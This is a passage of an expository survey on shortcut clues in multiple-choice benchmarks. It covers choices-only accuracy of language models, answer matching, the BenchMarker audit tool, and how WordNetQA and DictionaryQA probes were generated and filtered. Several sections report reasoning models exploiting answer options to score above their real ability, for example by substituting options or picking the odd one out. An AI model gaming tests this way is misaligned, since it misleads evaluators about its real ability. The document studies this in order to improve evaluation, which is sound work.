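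Finally, a model might infer the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the plain choices-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than a random question from the test set. They also read 50 of the questions LLaMA-2 had written for ARC before choosing the right option. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the written question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the real one. When LLaMA-2 had chosen a wrong option, its question never matched the real one. Some of its choices-only success may therefore have come from reconstructing the question, which is hard to call a shortcut.

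### Reasoning models without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They drew 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark covering 285 subjects. Every model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. This time they gave the models no solved examples and told them to use "any strategy necessary".

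All the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing when given only the answer choices, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. The table gives choices-only accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
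|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

Models had most of their advantage over guessing without any reasoning, and longer reasoning added little. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made it write much more but increased its choices-only accuracy only slightly. The wording of the prompt matters somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on ARC with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3% when a standard prompt replaced one that said to use "any strategy necessary", and a preliminary check suggested that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer.

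On ARC and MMLU, models were much more accurate with the question than without it. On Super GPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with or without the question when they did not reason, so clues in the options could account for nearly all of their scores with the question. When they did reason, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it.

### What reasoning traces can show

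Researchers have usually taken high accuracy on partial input as a sign of a flawed dataset. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Balepur and colleagues argue that success from the choices alone is not always a flaw, because a model may reach the answer using the knowledge that the item tests. Their evidence is reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers.

One researcher read 180 reasoning traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model produced on ARC when shown only the answer options, and sorted the reasoning into five strategies: recalling facts about an option, ruling out false options, naming a pattern among the options, guessing the question, and using a shallow cue. Some traces used shallow cues, such as 1.5 looking like the "messiest" number, but the other strategies were more common. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces, with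 93% agreement.

In one published trace, a model given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium wrote that trees are the only renewable resource and aluminium the only metal. It then wrote that "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" was the more likely exam question, and chose trees. When models guessed a question on ARC and picked the right option, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when they picked a wrong option. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. No guess repeated the original wording, which makes memorisation less likely, though Balepur and colleagues could not rule it out.

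This argument depends on the traces reflecting how the models chose, which the researchers checked in three ways. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not make them switch methods. GPT-5 correctly predicted a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted obvious oddities in 42 items, such as a duplicate of the right answer or the option "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

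All three checks are fairly easy to pass. A model that picked an option on a hunch and then wrote a justification would also keep its answer and produce a trace that points to it. The planted oddities were blatant, but a model could use clues as slight as those in SNLI without mentioning them. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

The contrast between 83% and 9% also doesn't show whether the model reasons from question to option or from option to question, because it fits both equally well. Suppose a model facing oil, coal, trees and aluminium picks trees or aluminium at random, then makes up a question to suit its choice. If it picks trees, it will probably write a question about renewable resources and match the original. If it picks aluminium, it will write one about metals and miss. Its questions would match in nearly all its successes and almost none of its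 failures, although it never used a question to find an answer.

Models guessed the question no more often in successful traces than in failed ones (p = 0.91 on ARC), and GPT-5 did no better than chance at telling from a trace whether the answer was right. The traces do show that current models can often reconstruct a missing question, since most options would fit many questions other than the real one. But they don't show how much of the accuracy above 25% depends on that ability.

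A more direct test is to change an option and see how the model's answer changes. In one example from Balepur and colleagues, the question is which of four objects could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is just as good an answer, and Gemini chose the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three all heat or preserve things. Knowledge of exothermic reactions would have given the right answer both times, so Gemini's first success was due to a shortcut.

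In the new version, the odd one out is now a wrong answer. This works well for one item, but if benchmark makers changed every item this way, avoiding the odd one out would become a useful rule.

### A classifier trained on the options

A prompted model has to use any clues without being trained to. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, instead trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training items, or on half of the test items if there were none, and measured accuracy on items held back from training.

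The last column below estimates the share of items that can be answered from the clues alone. It applies the correction for guessing from the SNLI example to their results: (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). All figures are per cent. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. MMMU-Pro asks about images, which the classifier did not see either.

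| Benchmark | Choices-only accuracy | Chance | Share decided by clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93 | 25 | 91 |
| HellaSwag | 87 | 25 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83 | 50 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 51 | 10 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 10 | 34 |
| Super GPQA | 34 | 10 | 27 |
| MMLU | 39 | 25 | 19 |

Two of these benchmarks were built to fix flaws in earlier ones. TruthfulQA version 2, which has only one wrong option per question, was released after a case study showed that picking the odd one out of the original four options often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag consists of items selected because they were harder for models to answer without the question. Prompted models score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. A revision that targets clues used by prompted models can evidently leave other clues in place.

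Distractors written by language models seem to worsen the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors for the MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro, and the share of items that can be answered from the clues is nearly twice as high as in MMLU. On another imitation of MMLU, for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options, the classifier reached 61%.

These scores are harder to explain by reconstruction of the question, although a trained language model could learn to do that too. Training accounts for much of the result, since the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted without training. The classifier therefore measures how far right and wrong options differ, and a model given the whole item may never use those differences, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. The differences are still a reason for benchmark builders to worry, because model developers tend to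 train on data that resembles popular tests.

### Answers without options

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model receives only the question and writes an answer, so it cannot use clues in the options. A second language model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. In the more common practice, a language model judges the answer without a reference, so it has to solve the problem itself.

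To find the most accurate marking method, they first used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems and compared each method's verdicts with the program's, item by item. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement with correct marking (π) |
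|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Options shown one at a time, each marked true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

When multiple choice misjudged whether the model could solve a problem, 85% of the errors were credit for problems it could not solve without the options. Showing the options one at a time gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but was much less accurate about which problems the model had solved.

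Most benchmark questions have answers in words, which a simple program cannot check. For such questions, two people graded free-form answers from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compared each answer with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers they accepted.

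On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o Mini rose in the ranking, while some open-weight models fell. Models also wrote shorter responses without options, which offset the cost of running the matching model.

The main limitation is that many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options or have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed these, which eliminated more than half of the questions and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. They did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard.

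*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) has the broadest comparison of scores with and without options, covering 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It varied whether a model saw the options before reasoning, after reasoning or not at all. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first than when they had none, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 was an exception because it scored 77.34% without options, leaving at most 23 points to gain.

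Part of any such gap comes from lucky guesses, so Raman and colleagues define exploitation as what remains once guessing is accounted for. With k options, accuracy A<sub>MC</sub> when the model sees them and A<sub>FT</sub> when it answers freely:

E = (A<sub>MC</sub> − 1/k) − A<sub>FT</sub> × (k − 1)/k

A model might score 90% with four options and 60% without them. Guessing at random on the 40% of problems it cannot solve without options would add 10 points, bringing it to 70%. E is the difference between that 70% and the actual 90%, or 0.20. Nearly every model had a positive E.

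Picking the option nearest to a slightly wrong answer, which would be a harmless explanation, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The timing of the options mattered more. When a model without built-in reasoning worked through the question before seeing the options, and then had to answer with a single letter, its multiple-choice score remained a good guide to how well it answered without options. Scores were inflated when models could reason about the options. In mathematics, for example, a model can substitute each option into the equation, which takes some skill but less than solving it.

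Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. This statement replaced the right answer in one of every k questions, where k is the number of options. Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they worked out an answer before choosing from the altered options than when they saw all the options before reasoning. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the replacement statement in 58% of cases and a wrong option in the rest.

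The gap of 30 to 40 points is probably too large. Raman and colleagues marked free answers with fixed rules that compare numbers and formulas. Like exact match, these rules can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. They also removed unsuitable questions by searching for phrases such as "which of the following", which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions before a further check that the rules could mark the answer. Human graders working for Chandak and colleagues rejected more than half of the questions they saw, so some that Raman and colleagues kept may have been impossible to answer without options. The drop of just over 20 points on GPQA-Diamond is a safer estimate because people vetted the questions and the marking was more flexible, although it comes from one small benchmark.

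The two groups' results on MMLU-Pro seem to conflict. After correcting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro's options were less useful than MMLU's to nearly all the models they prompted with options alone, but they were more useful to the trained classifier. Both results can be true if GPT-4 Turbo's distractors share stylistic patterns that a classifier learns from thousands of examples but a prompted model does not detect. Reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from MMLU's. The conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* concludes that harder distractors do not reliably solve the problem, and adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake.

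### Deciding which items are flawed

If choices-only success can be legitimate, a benchmark's makers need a way to tell which items to fix. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks items for shortcuts, contamination and breaches of 19 rules that educators use in writing exam questions. It checks for shortcuts in three steps.

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each reason about the options without the question, choose one, and then guess what the question was.
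2. The tool takes a majority vote on whether the models solved the item.
3. Another language model compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool flags the item if the models solved it but the guess does not match.

In one of the researchers' examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the right answer is the can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. If it then guesses that the question was about beverages, the tool flags the item. Another model might infer from the other three options, which do not degrade, that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The item then passes, because the model has in effect answered the real question.

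The rule can err in both directions. A model may choose the can because it is the only drink, then infer from that choice that the question is about recycling, and the tool would miss the shortcut. This is a risk because the models choose an option before they guess the question. A model may also find the answer by correctly rejecting three statements as false but then guess the wrong question, and the tool would flag an item that the model solved with relevant knowledge.

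To validate the shortcut detector, people compared the guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs in 82% of cases, while labelling every item sound would have matched in 64%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. This supports the third step of the procedure but does not test the assumption behind the rule, because people judged whether two questions meant the same thing, not whether a model had used a shallow cue.

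Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It flagged 12% of MMLU, 31% of HellaSwag and over a fifth of Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. For some benchmarks, the flagged share differs greatly from choices-only accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the three models solved 83% of the items without the question, but only 6% remained after the tool set aside those with a matching guess.

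The 6% figure probably understates TruthfulQA's problem. Raman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a decision tree, a simple program that applies a few yes-or-no rules, got almost 80% of TruthfulQA right without the questions. Such a program cannot reconstruct the missing questions, so it must have used clues in the options. An item may therefore contain a clue that a simple rule can use and also allow a strong model to guess its question. BenchMarker counts such an item as sound, so its percentages are best read as a minimum for the share of items with clues.

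The audit offers some evidence on whether models use the shortcuts when they can see the question. If they did, they should score higher on flagged items. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. Flagged items may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual question that nobody would guess, but the comparison gives no sign that these particular shortcuts raise ordinary scores much.

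Badly written items had a clearer effect. Models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more of the 19 rules and 84% on the others. Removing the faulty items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the rankings less. Benchmarks taken from school and university exams had far fewer item-writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or programs.

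### Repairs that add new flaws

BenchMarker can also be used to compare benchmarks with their revised versions. The figures below are percentages, and the last column shows the average accuracy of the same ten models. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with corrected answers.

| Benchmark | Items flagged for shortcuts | Writing rules broken per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12 | 12 | 79 |
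| MMLU-Redux | 13 | 12 | 81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 15 | 63 |
| HellaSwag | 31 | 42 | 78 |
| GoldenSwag | 34 | 44 | 84 |

Models score 16 points lower on MMLU-Pro, as its makers intended, but some of that difficulty is spurious. The tool flagged implausible distractors in 17% of items, up from 7%, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero", but a language model had added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct. A model that gets the physics right still has to choose between the two, and will lose the mark half the time.

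GoldenSwag similarly reduces some flaws but has more of another. As intended, the share of items with several correct endings fell from 18% to 4%, and the share whose options differ noticeably in length fell from 52% to 43%. But grammatical mismatches between the text and its endings rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because the items were filtered automatically.

Using language models to repair the items helped only partly. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model items from TruthfulQA with a list of the writing errors found in each. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error. These figures are uncertain because the tool itself makes mistakes. Even the best single model agreed only moderately with people on writing errors (κ = 0.53). The changes of two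 or three points in the table could be noise, but the doubling of MMLU-Pro items with more than one correct option is less likely to be.

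## Building test questions from WordNet and a dictionary

Finished benchmarks are hard to fix partly because nobody controlled how their distractors relate to the right answers. Researchers gain that control by generating questions from a resource in which experts have already recorded the answers. Richardson and Sabharwal (2020), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, did this to test knowledge of what words mean and of which concepts are kinds of which others. They built four probes from WordNet, together called WordNetQA, and a fifth from a dictionary, called DictionaryQA. These probes also contained clues to the answers, which Richardson and Sabharwal found only because they had trained classifiers to look for them.

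### Why generate the questions

Richardson and Sabharwal wanted to know whether models that do well on school science questions have the basic knowledge those questions seem to need. Existing benchmarks could not settle this, for two reasons. When crowdworkers decide what to write, researchers have little control over what a question means or what background knowledge it requires. Questions from real exams tend to mix several skills, so a model that gets ARC's barometer question wrong may not know what a barometer is, or may know that but not what air pressure is, and researchers can't tell which from the wrong answer.

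The probes test definitions and "is a kind of" relations because science benchmarks depend heavily on both. An earlier manual analysis of one benchmark found that about 20% of the sampled questions explicitly involved a definition and about 18% an "is a kind of" fact. There is therefore reason to expect a model trained on such benchmarks to have this knowledge. That reason doesn't apply to language models trained only to predict words, which most earlier probing studies tested, usually with fill-in-the-blank sentences that had one-word answers.

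Earlier work had already generated test items from expert sources. *Inference is Everything*, by White, Rastogi and colleagues, automatically turned existing linguistic annotations into inference items. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models Through Semantic Fragments*, an earlier study by the two researchers who built the new probes and others, generated a separate dataset for each of several phenomena, such as comparatives and quantifiers. The new probes applied the idea to multiple-choice questions and much larger sources.

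### WordNet as a set of triples

WordNet covers about 117,000 English concepts. Each concept groups the words that share one meaning and has a short definition, called a gloss. About 33,000 concepts have example sentences. A word with several meanings belongs to several concepts. In Open English Wordnet (2024), which continues the original database, the verb "recite" belongs to five concepts, including ones defined as "repeat aloud from memory" and "specify individually". WordNet also links many concepts to a more general concept, called a hypernym, and to more specific ones, called hyponyms.

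Richardson and Sabharwal represent all of this as triples of the form (relation, source, target). The source is always a concept, and the target can be another concept, a word, a sentence or a definition. The first meaning of "recite" yields triples such as these:

- (def, recite, "repeat aloud from memory")
- (ex, recite, "she recited a poem")
- (lemma, recite, "recite")
- (isa↑, recite, repeat)
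- (isa↓, recite, count)

The relation "ex" gives an example sentence for the concept, and "lemma" gives a word for it. The upward arrow leads to a more general concept (reciting is a kind of repeating), and the downward arrow leads to a more specific one.

A template then combines several triples into a question and its answer. Each probe has a set of templates modelled on the wording of the science benchmarks. The table shows one template from each set, slightly shortened, where s is an example sentence, w is a word and d is a definition.

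| Probe | Question | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | In the sentence [s], the word [w] is best defined as | [d] | "nestled", in a sentence about a baby's head: "position comfortably" |
| Hypernymy | In [s], [w] is best described as a type of | a more general word, with its definition | "eluded", in a sentence about a thief: escape |
| Hyponymy | Given [s], which of these is a specific type of [w]? | a more specific word, with its definition | "arrival": crash landing |
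| Synonymy | Which words best correspond to [d]? | the words for that concept | a grammatical category in inflected languages: gender |

The example sentence shows which meaning of the word the question is about. From "he cashed a check at the bank", for instance, a model can tell that "bank" means a financial institution. The sentence may also help with rare words. Richardson and Sabharwal chose WordNet over ConceptNet, another large collection of linked concepts, mainly because WordNet supplies these sentences and the glosses.

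### Chains of links and sister concepts

The links can be followed further than one step. Counting is a kind of reciting and reciting a kind of repeating, so counting is also a kind of repeating. To collect such facts, Richardson and Sabharwal define a set called HOPS for a concept c and a direction r, which is up or down:

HOPS(c, r) := {(isa<sup>r</sup>, c, c′) ∈ T<sub>i</sub>} ∪ HOPS(c′, r)

T<sub>i</sub> is the set of all "is a kind of" triples. The first part of the definition takes every direct link from c to a neighbour c′ in the chosen direction. The second part applies the same definition to each c′, and so on, so the result covers everything above c or everything below it, depending on the direction. A question about a direct link is a one-hop question, and one about a neighbour's neighbour is a two-hop question. The default limit is five hops because few WordNet concepts have longer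 chains.

Each question has four distractors, which can come from the same network. For a hypernymy question about c, some come from HOPS(c, ↓), the concepts below c. These are closely related to c, but the relation runs the wrong way. Others come from what Richardson and Sabharwal call the sister family. Writing b for a sister of c, the definition is:

SISTER<sub>ℓ</sub>(c) := {x ∈ HOPS<sub>ℓ−1</sub>(b, ↓) | (isa↑, c, c′) ∈ T<sub>i</sub>, (isa↑, b, c′) ∈ T<sub>i</sub>, b ≠ c}

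The conditions on the right require b and c to be different concepts with the same parent c′. For ℓ = 1, the family contains only these sisters. For ℓ = 2 it also includes their children, for ℓ = 3 their grandchildren, and so on. ℓ therefore limits how far a distractor may be from c in the network.

The verb "count" is a complete example. In DanNet, a Danish word database that links to the English WordNet, the entry for *count* has "recite" directly above it and "count down" directly below. WordNet's entry for *recite* also lists "spell" and "say" under "recite", which makes them sisters of "count", and "misspell" is a kind of spelling. The question reads: In the sentence "The toddler could count", the word "count" is a type of which event? The five options follow, with glosses from Vocabulary.com's entry for *recite*, where the definition of "recite" matches WordNet's word for word.

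| Option | Definition shown with it | Relation to "count" |
|---|---|---|
| recite | repeat aloud from memory | parent, and the right answer |
| count down | count backwards | child |
| spell | orally recite the letters of or give the spelling of | sister |
| say | recite or repeat a fixed text | sister |
| misspell | spell incorrectly | child of a sister |

Richardson and Sabharwal use this sentence and answer as an example in the 2019 preprint of their paper, with all of these distractors except "say". A model that matches words by general relatedness would probably choose "count down", because it contains the word "count". To reject it, the model has to know that counting is more general than counting down. To reject "spell" and "say", it has to know that neither includes counting, although both are as close to reciting as counting is.

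Hyponymy questions reverse this, so the right answer is more specific than the concept and distractors can be more general. If the question asked for a specific type of counting, "count down" would be right and "recite" could be a distractor. Definition and synonymy questions use distractors that are more general than the concept, more specific, or at the same level. All four WordNet probes also include versions with random distractors, which should be the easiest to reject.

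### Semantic clusters and the size of the probes

Many questions can be generated about the same concept. The question about the toddler's counting could have four random distractors in place of the related ones, or "repeat", two hops up, as the right answer. Richardson and Sabharwal call all the questions of one probe type about one concept a semantic cluster. Within a cluster, they vary the number of hops and the distractors.

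Their preprint gives three examples. The cluster for "trousers" has six questions on trousers being a garment, clothing, a commodity and consumer goods. The cluster for "oppose", in the sense of resisting a motion, has 24 questions, six each on protesting, vetoing, demonstrating and killing as ways of opposing something. "Killing" makes sense here only with its gloss, since it presumably means killing a proposal, as a board might. The third cluster has seven questions on a poet laureate being a poet, a writer and a communicator.

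Clusters make it possible to test whether a model knows a concept or has merely answered one question about it correctly, which is the purpose of cluster accuracy, the share of concepts for which every answer is right. In the published version, the five probes have these sizes:

| Probe | Distinct questions | Including varied distractors | Concepts | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 19,705 | 35,094 | 7,849 | 5 |
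| Hyponymy | 6,697 | 35,243 | 3,452 | 11 |
| Synonymy | 28,254 | 91,069 | 15,632 | 6 |
| Definitions | 31,380 | 148,662 | 15,159 | 10 |
| Word sense (DictionaryQA) | about 7,000 | – | about 7,000 | 1 |

The four WordNet probes contain about 310,000 questions in total, roughly 40 times as many as ARC. Richardson and Sabharwal set aside at most 3,000 questions per probe for inoculation and kept the rest for development and testing. Most benchmarks use the larger part of their data for training, but a probe needs little training data because it is meant to measure existing knowledge. The large development set also leaves enough questions for detailed comparisons, such as between three-hop questions with sister distractors and those with random ones.

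### DictionaryQA

The fifth probe tests whether a model can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Its questions come from GCIDE, a free English dictionary built largely from a 1913 edition of Webster's. GCIDE has no links between concepts, so Richardson and Sabharwal treated each of its 155,000 entries as a separate meaning. They wrote questions only about the 33,000 entries that have an example sentence, with the template they used for WordNet definitions.

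The distractors are the word's other definitions. For example, the dictionary's definitions of "gift" include an inborn talent (with the example "a gift for speaking"), something given without payment, and a bribe. A question using that example would have the first definition as the correct answer and the other two as distractors. If a word had too few meanings to fill five options, the program added random definitions from elsewhere in the dictionary.

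The first version of this design had a serious flaw. A simple classifier that saw only the options picked the right definition 56% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The design had seemed safe because all the definitions of "gift" were real definitions from the same dictionary and appeared to differ only in whether they fit the sentence.

After several attempts at filtering, Richardson and Sabharwal traced part of the problem to entries without example sentences. In the example, only the talent entry has one. Since every question needed a sentence, the right answer always came from an entry that had one, while distractors could come from either kind. Any systematic difference between the two kinds of definition, such as length or style, would help identify the right answer. They don't report what the difference was, but removing the distractors from entries without sentences lowered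 the classifier's accuracy to 32.1% on the final test questions.

The 56% thus resulted from an editorial habit of the dictionary's compilers combined with a reasonable decision about which entries to use, not from anything crowdworkers did.

### Classifiers that see only the options

The classifier that exposed this flaw was one of several baselines that Richardson and Sabharwal trained directly on 3,000 questions from each probe. The choices-only baselines score each option without using the question, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI worked without the premise. One uses GloVe, which represents each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Two others use BERT and RoBERTa, whose representation of a word depends on the words around it. The table gives their accuracy on the final test questions, in per cent. The last column corrects the best of the three scores for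 guessing, as before, with chance at 20%.

| Probe | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa | Share decided by clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 26.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 11 |
| Word sense | 32.1 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 15 |
| Hyponymy | 34.4 | 35.1 | 37.5 | 22 |
| Synonymy | 36.1 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Hypernymy | 46.0 | 54.4 | 57.3 | 47 |

Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that the partial-input baselines performed poorly except on hypernymy. That is fair for definitions, but it understates how well the baselines did on synonymy, where RoBERTa, without seeing the questions, scored twice as high as random guessing.

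On hypernymy, the choices-only scores on the development questions were even higher, at 63.8% for BERT and 62.3% for RoBERTa. To prevent this, Richardson and Sabharwal had filtered the questions with a GloVe baseline that looks for the odd one out among the options. They had also tried to keep the training and test questions from sharing answers or distractors, but they could not identify the clue that remained.

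The way the probe was built may explain its high choices-only accuracy, though this is a conjecture. In the example about counting, "recite" is the most general of the five options because the other four are all kinds of reciting. The rules for choosing distractors produce this pattern. Sisters, their descendants and everything below c all lie below the parent concept, so a right answer taken from above c is more general than any of them. A classifier could learn to prefer general terms without reading the question. Keeping the training and test answers separate would not prevent this, since the preference also applies to words the classifier has not seen. In the hyponymy probe, distractors can be more general than the right answer or about as specific, so the same rule would be less useful, and choices-only accuracy is much lower. Adding distractors as general as the right answer, taken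 from other parts of WordNet, would test this explanation.

The choice of baseline also mattered. GloVe scored 46.0% on hypernymy, well above chance, so it detected part of the bias, but RoBERTa scored 11 points higher on the same questions. On the development questions, the gap between GloVe and BERT was 21 points. Filtering with a GloVe baseline therefore left many clues that stronger models could use, as also happened with GoldenSwag. Richardson and Sabharwal recommend using the best available models even for partial-input baselines.

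A flawed probe can look difficult when only weak models are tested on it. On the hypernymy test, a GloVe-based network that saw both the question and the options scored 47.0%, only one point above the GloVe baseline that saw the options alone. A similar network using ELMo, an early system that takes the surrounding words into account, scored 51.5%. RoBERTa, trained on the same number of questions, scored 57.3% without seeing the question. Someone who saw only the GloVe and ELMo results might think the probe was too hard for ordinary networks, even though a model can score higher using just the options.

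Even when choices-only accuracy is low, similarity between the question and the right option can give away the answer, a problem SQuAD also had. To check for this, Richardson and Sabharwal picked the option whose words were, on average, most similar to the question's words. Accuracy was between 28.8% and 33.1% on the five probes, so simple word matching helps little. A trained network could find less obvious connections, and the GloVe-based network with access to the question reached 64.2% on hyponymy.

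As with Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier, a clue that these baselines learned from 3,000 examples may not affect a science model that has not been trained on the probe. But after inoculation, the model may have learned the clue along with the question format. A hypernymy score after inoculation is therefore best compared with the 54% to 64% that BERT and RoBERTa reached without the question, not with 20%.

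Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, have since turned this kind of check into a standard procedure for benchmarks that combine text and images. They argue that designers should try to game their own tests before others do. According to the project page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, the procedure fine-tunes a language model on the text of the test items, without the images, using cross-validation. It divides the items into several parts and, for each part, trains on the others and tests on that one. Each item thus gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

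The procedure goes further than Richardson and Sabharwal's in two ways. First, it gives every item a bias score, so designers can remove the worst items in rounds. Removing all distractors from entries without sentences, by contrast, requires knowing what is wrong. Second, it has a version that uses a simpler model and hand-chosen text features to show which patterns reveal the answers. A similar audit might have identified the clue in the hypernymy probe. Removing items by score still works only as well as the scoring model, as the GloVe filter showed.

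### Human scores

A program-generated probe needs a human baseline to show whether people can answer its questions. Richardson and Sabharwal used two procedures to obtain human baselines, and the resulting figures measure different things.

For definitions and synonymy, Richardson and Sabharwal took a random sample of 500 test questions and had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answer each one. The answer most workers gave counted as the human answer, and it was right for 91.2% of the definition questions and 87.4% of the synonymy questions. They call these figures conservative because the workers had almost no training and took no qualifying test.

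Majority voting, however, raises the measured human accuracy. If five workers each independently answered 80% of questions correctly, at least three of them would be right on about 94%. The gain is smaller in practice because real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, but the figures are still for small groups, and an average worker would probably score lower.

For hypernymy, hyponymy and word sense, the researchers built smaller test sets and removed questions that annotators had answered incorrectly. The sets had around 2,000 questions for the two WordNet probes and 1,100 for the dictionary probe, and human scores were 96%, 95.5% and 95.6%, respectively. High scores are expected after this filtering. They show that the remaining questions are answerable, but not how well people would do on the questions as the program generated them. The difference between 96% for hypernyms and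 87.4% for synonyms therefore doesn't show that people find hypernyms easier.

Choices-only scores also fell after filtering. On the preprint's test questions, which did not have this human check, BERT and RoBERTa scored 61.2% and 63.0% on hypernymy without seeing the question. In the published version they scored 54.4% and 57.3%. Some of the clues may have been in faulty questions, but the probe also shrank by almost half between the two versions, so filtering may not be the only cause. Questions that people answer almost perfectly can still contain clues, because annotators see the question and have no reason to look for patterns across thousands of items.

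### Generated and human-written questions compared

Automatic generation costs almost nothing per question and lets a researcher change one property at a time, such as the number of hops, while keeping everything else fixed. It also covers facts that people would not think to mention. Crowdworkers writing questions about trousers would probably ask about legs and belts, and few would ask whether trousers are a commodity.

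That last example also shows a weakness. Someone who knows what trousers are might hesitate over "commodity", or over calling a poet laureate a "communicator", because these categories reflect how WordNet's editors organised the language. In the question about the toddler, "say" counts as wrong because WordNet lists saying and counting side by side under reciting. But WordNet's definition of "say" here is "recite or repeat a fixed text", which is arguably what a toddler does when counting to ten. A model that chose "say" could therefore be marked wrong without having misunderstood counting.

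Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge that expert sources contain errors and that nobody can check hundreds of thousands of generated questions by hand. In the preprint they report that people agreed well with one another on samples, and that human and model scores followed the same trends across question types. The agreement is reassuring, but if people also do worse on the types that models find hard, some of the models' errors there may be due to unclear questions rather than missing knowledge.

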